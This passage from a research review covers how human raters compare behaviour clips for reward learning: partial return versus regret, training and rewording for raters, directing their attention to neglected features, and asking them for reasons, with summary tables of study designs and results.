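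Most learners assume that people compare clips by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Another possibility is regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the most reward a player can expect from situation s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the most they can expect if they first take action a there, so V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the expected reward they lose by taking that action.

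In the game, each move loses a point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the goal is 10 moves away, so the best available total is 40. One clip shows three moves away from the goal that pick up two coins, and the other shows three moves towards the goal.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4 |
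| Towards the goal | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return prefers the coins 88% of the time, while someone who judges by regret prefers the move towards the goal 98% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong measure for either person will incorrectly infer what that person values.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the game's rewards, so that they could test each intervention against a known reward.

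| Intervention | People per group | More use of partial return | More use of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the measure beside each clip | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no clear effect |

Showing people the measure isn't practical, because calculating it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training people and rewording the question don't require that reward. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

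These interventions usually improved the learned rewards. But when people were taught to use partial return, their choices fit the learner's assumption and still produced a worse reward than untrained people's choices did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the reward often can't be identified from partial return. Regret training failed to transfer to the second game, possibly because it tired people, who reported more trouble focusing than those who learned partial return.

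Teaching people to judge by regret also had less room to help, because they already judged that way. In the second game, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. Changing the learner's assumption may therefore be easier than changing the raters.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, so that they would consider luck as well as the quality of decisions. The question significantly shifted choices towards regret, which leaves out luck, but not towards the intended measure.

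This matters most when raters judge many steps of behaviour, such as an AI agent's work on a long task. For single answers, the measures largely coincide. The question about immediate outcomes also encourages people to ignore where a path leads, so it makes them simplify in a way that matches the learner's assumptions and doesn't help them notice anything they had overlooked.

### Telling raters what to compare

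Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address features that demonstrators overlook. For example, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people nearby. An earlier method of theirs uses the demonstrations to classify each feature as well taught, neglected or irrelevant.

The robot keeps what it learned about the features classified as well taught but discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, because people may care about a feature they neglected to teach. It then asks people to compare movements that differ in the neglected features. It can also tell them which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. The robot gives each feature its own attention multiplier, and when it makes this request, it sets the multipliers of all the other features to zero.

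Twelve people tried each combination of the two remedies, making 10 comparisons for each of two tasks. Discarding the unreliable conclusions and telling people what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The instructions also made the questions easier and reduced people's reported workload. This is the most direct evidence that designers can repair feature neglect by redirecting attention.

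The trial made the problem easier than it would usually be. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the diagnosis with these participants. They also told everyone the four objectives of the task. The results therefore show that people can apply a given objective when a robot reminds them of it, but not what they would have wanted without being told.

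Participants didn't clearly prefer to have the instructions. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked choosing how to balance the features. These comments point to a weakness in the method. If the designers ask the clarity rater to judge only correctness, the rater prefers Q to S with log odds of 3, and the learner can combine the missing correctness weight of 3 with its existing clarity weight of 1.

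But people may be more decisive when they have only one thing to consider. If the log odds doubled to 6, the learner would give correctness six times the weight of clarity. It would then score Q at 7, above an incorrect answer with a clarity of 5, although Q's true reward is 4 and the other answer's is 5. For the learner to find the right balance, the rater has to make some comparisons with both features in mind.

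Simulations by Merker and colleagues show a similar problem. When people had neglected only one feature, focusing on it helped at first. But after more questions the learned reward got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The researchers suggest gradually broadening the instructions but haven't tested this with people.

### Asking for reasons

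Another remedy is to have raters explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of robot paths and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers combined its score with an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and trained a simulated robot on the total. Three people then compared the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them.

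| What the reward model learned from | People's preference for its paths, lower weight | People's preference for its paths, higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoother rewards | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoother rewards | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The columns differ in how much weight the learned reward had in training. Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone. But discouraging large or rapidly changing rewards helped at least as much and requires no extra work from raters. Combining the two brought no further benefit in this test, so the reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the reward model from learning an erratic reward.

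Training language models on written reasons for preferences has given promising results. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned the explanations in the HelpSteer3 preference dataset into checklists, and trained models to match both the checklists and the final choices. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 76.8% to 82.9%. However, a model trained only on explanations could give a verdict that contradicted its own reasoning.

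*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related benefit from describing in writing what each preference is about. When the developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn cues such as text format. The descriptions helped the developers avoid mixing conflicting pairs.

Asking raters for reasons doesn't add a judgment they never made. The rater who judges only clarity would write "clearer" every time, and a model that learned from this reason would still ignore correctness. Designers could still spot the omission by noticing that nobody mentioned correctness. They should treat this evidence cautiously, because the choice experiments in economics found that people don't always report accurately which attributes they ignored.

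A list of reasons to tick may also prompt people to consider something they would otherwise have missed. The list would then change their judgment as well as record it, and the trial by Nayak and colleagues can't separate these effects.

### Revealing a preference or creating one

Directing attention is useful if it brings a rater's choices closer to the true reward, but it may also make people give a feature more weight just because someone mentioned it. The trials above don't show which happened. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Merker and colleagues taught people what to value, so their trials could measure how well people applied a standard but not whether the instructions changed what people wanted.

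Some evidence suggests that prompts can change judgments as well as reveal them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by language models changed how plausible people considered the answers to commonsense questions. People may have changed their judgments because the explanations pointed out good reasons, or simply because they were persuasive.

How noticeable a feature is might also explain why the judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked structure more, and jargon less, than the raters behind the training data. The researchers suggest that rewriting the answers made these features stand out. If so, drawing attention to a feature can raise or lower its apparent value, and judgments made when it stands out aren't necessarily closer to the true reward.

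To test whether asking raters to focus on a feature creates a preference, experimenters could use a feature that shouldn't matter, such as which of two equivalent words an answer uses. If raters start choosing by that word after being asked to focus on it, the request has created a preference. Experimenters could also point out a real error to one group of raters and give another group plenty of time to check the whole answer. If the two groups reach the same judgment, pointing out the error probably revealed a preference the raters already had.

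### What designers must know beforehand

Every remedy relies on something the designers know before they start, and this limits which omissions it can repair.

| Remedy | What designers need beforehand | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of suspect choices | A judge that recognizes the mistake | None, simulated labels |
| Add a bias term | A feature that shouldn't count, and how often it should appear | Labels from 227 annotators |
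| Retrain on rewritten pairs | A feature that people value less than the model does | Human judgments used for testing |
| Add predicted gaze | A model of how people usually read | No gaze recorded from the raters |
| Train raters or reword the question | The measure that the learner assumes | 9 to 43 people per group |
| Tell raters what to compare | A list of features, and which ones people neglected | 12 people |
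| Ask for reasons | For tick-box reasons, a list of them | Labels on 350 pairs, three blind judges |

To correct labels after they are collected, designers usually have to know which influence to remove. Correction can work well when the reward model has added a bias or when some raters made the right choice. If all the raters overlooked a feature, correction can restore it only by using an outside source of knowledge, such as a judge that checks facts.

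To direct raters' attention to a feature, such as an error in a calculation, designers can ask whether it matters without deciding how much it should matter. But they have to think of the feature first. Joint inference of a reward and a construal has the same limitation.

The remedies also differ in what happens when designers choose the wrong feature. If designers treat length as a bias when people value thorough answers, the correction removes a real preference, and collecting more votes won't reveal the mistake. If they instead ask raters to compare options on a feature that doesn't matter, raters can still split evenly, and the learner will then give the feature no weight, unless the question itself has persuaded raters to care about it.
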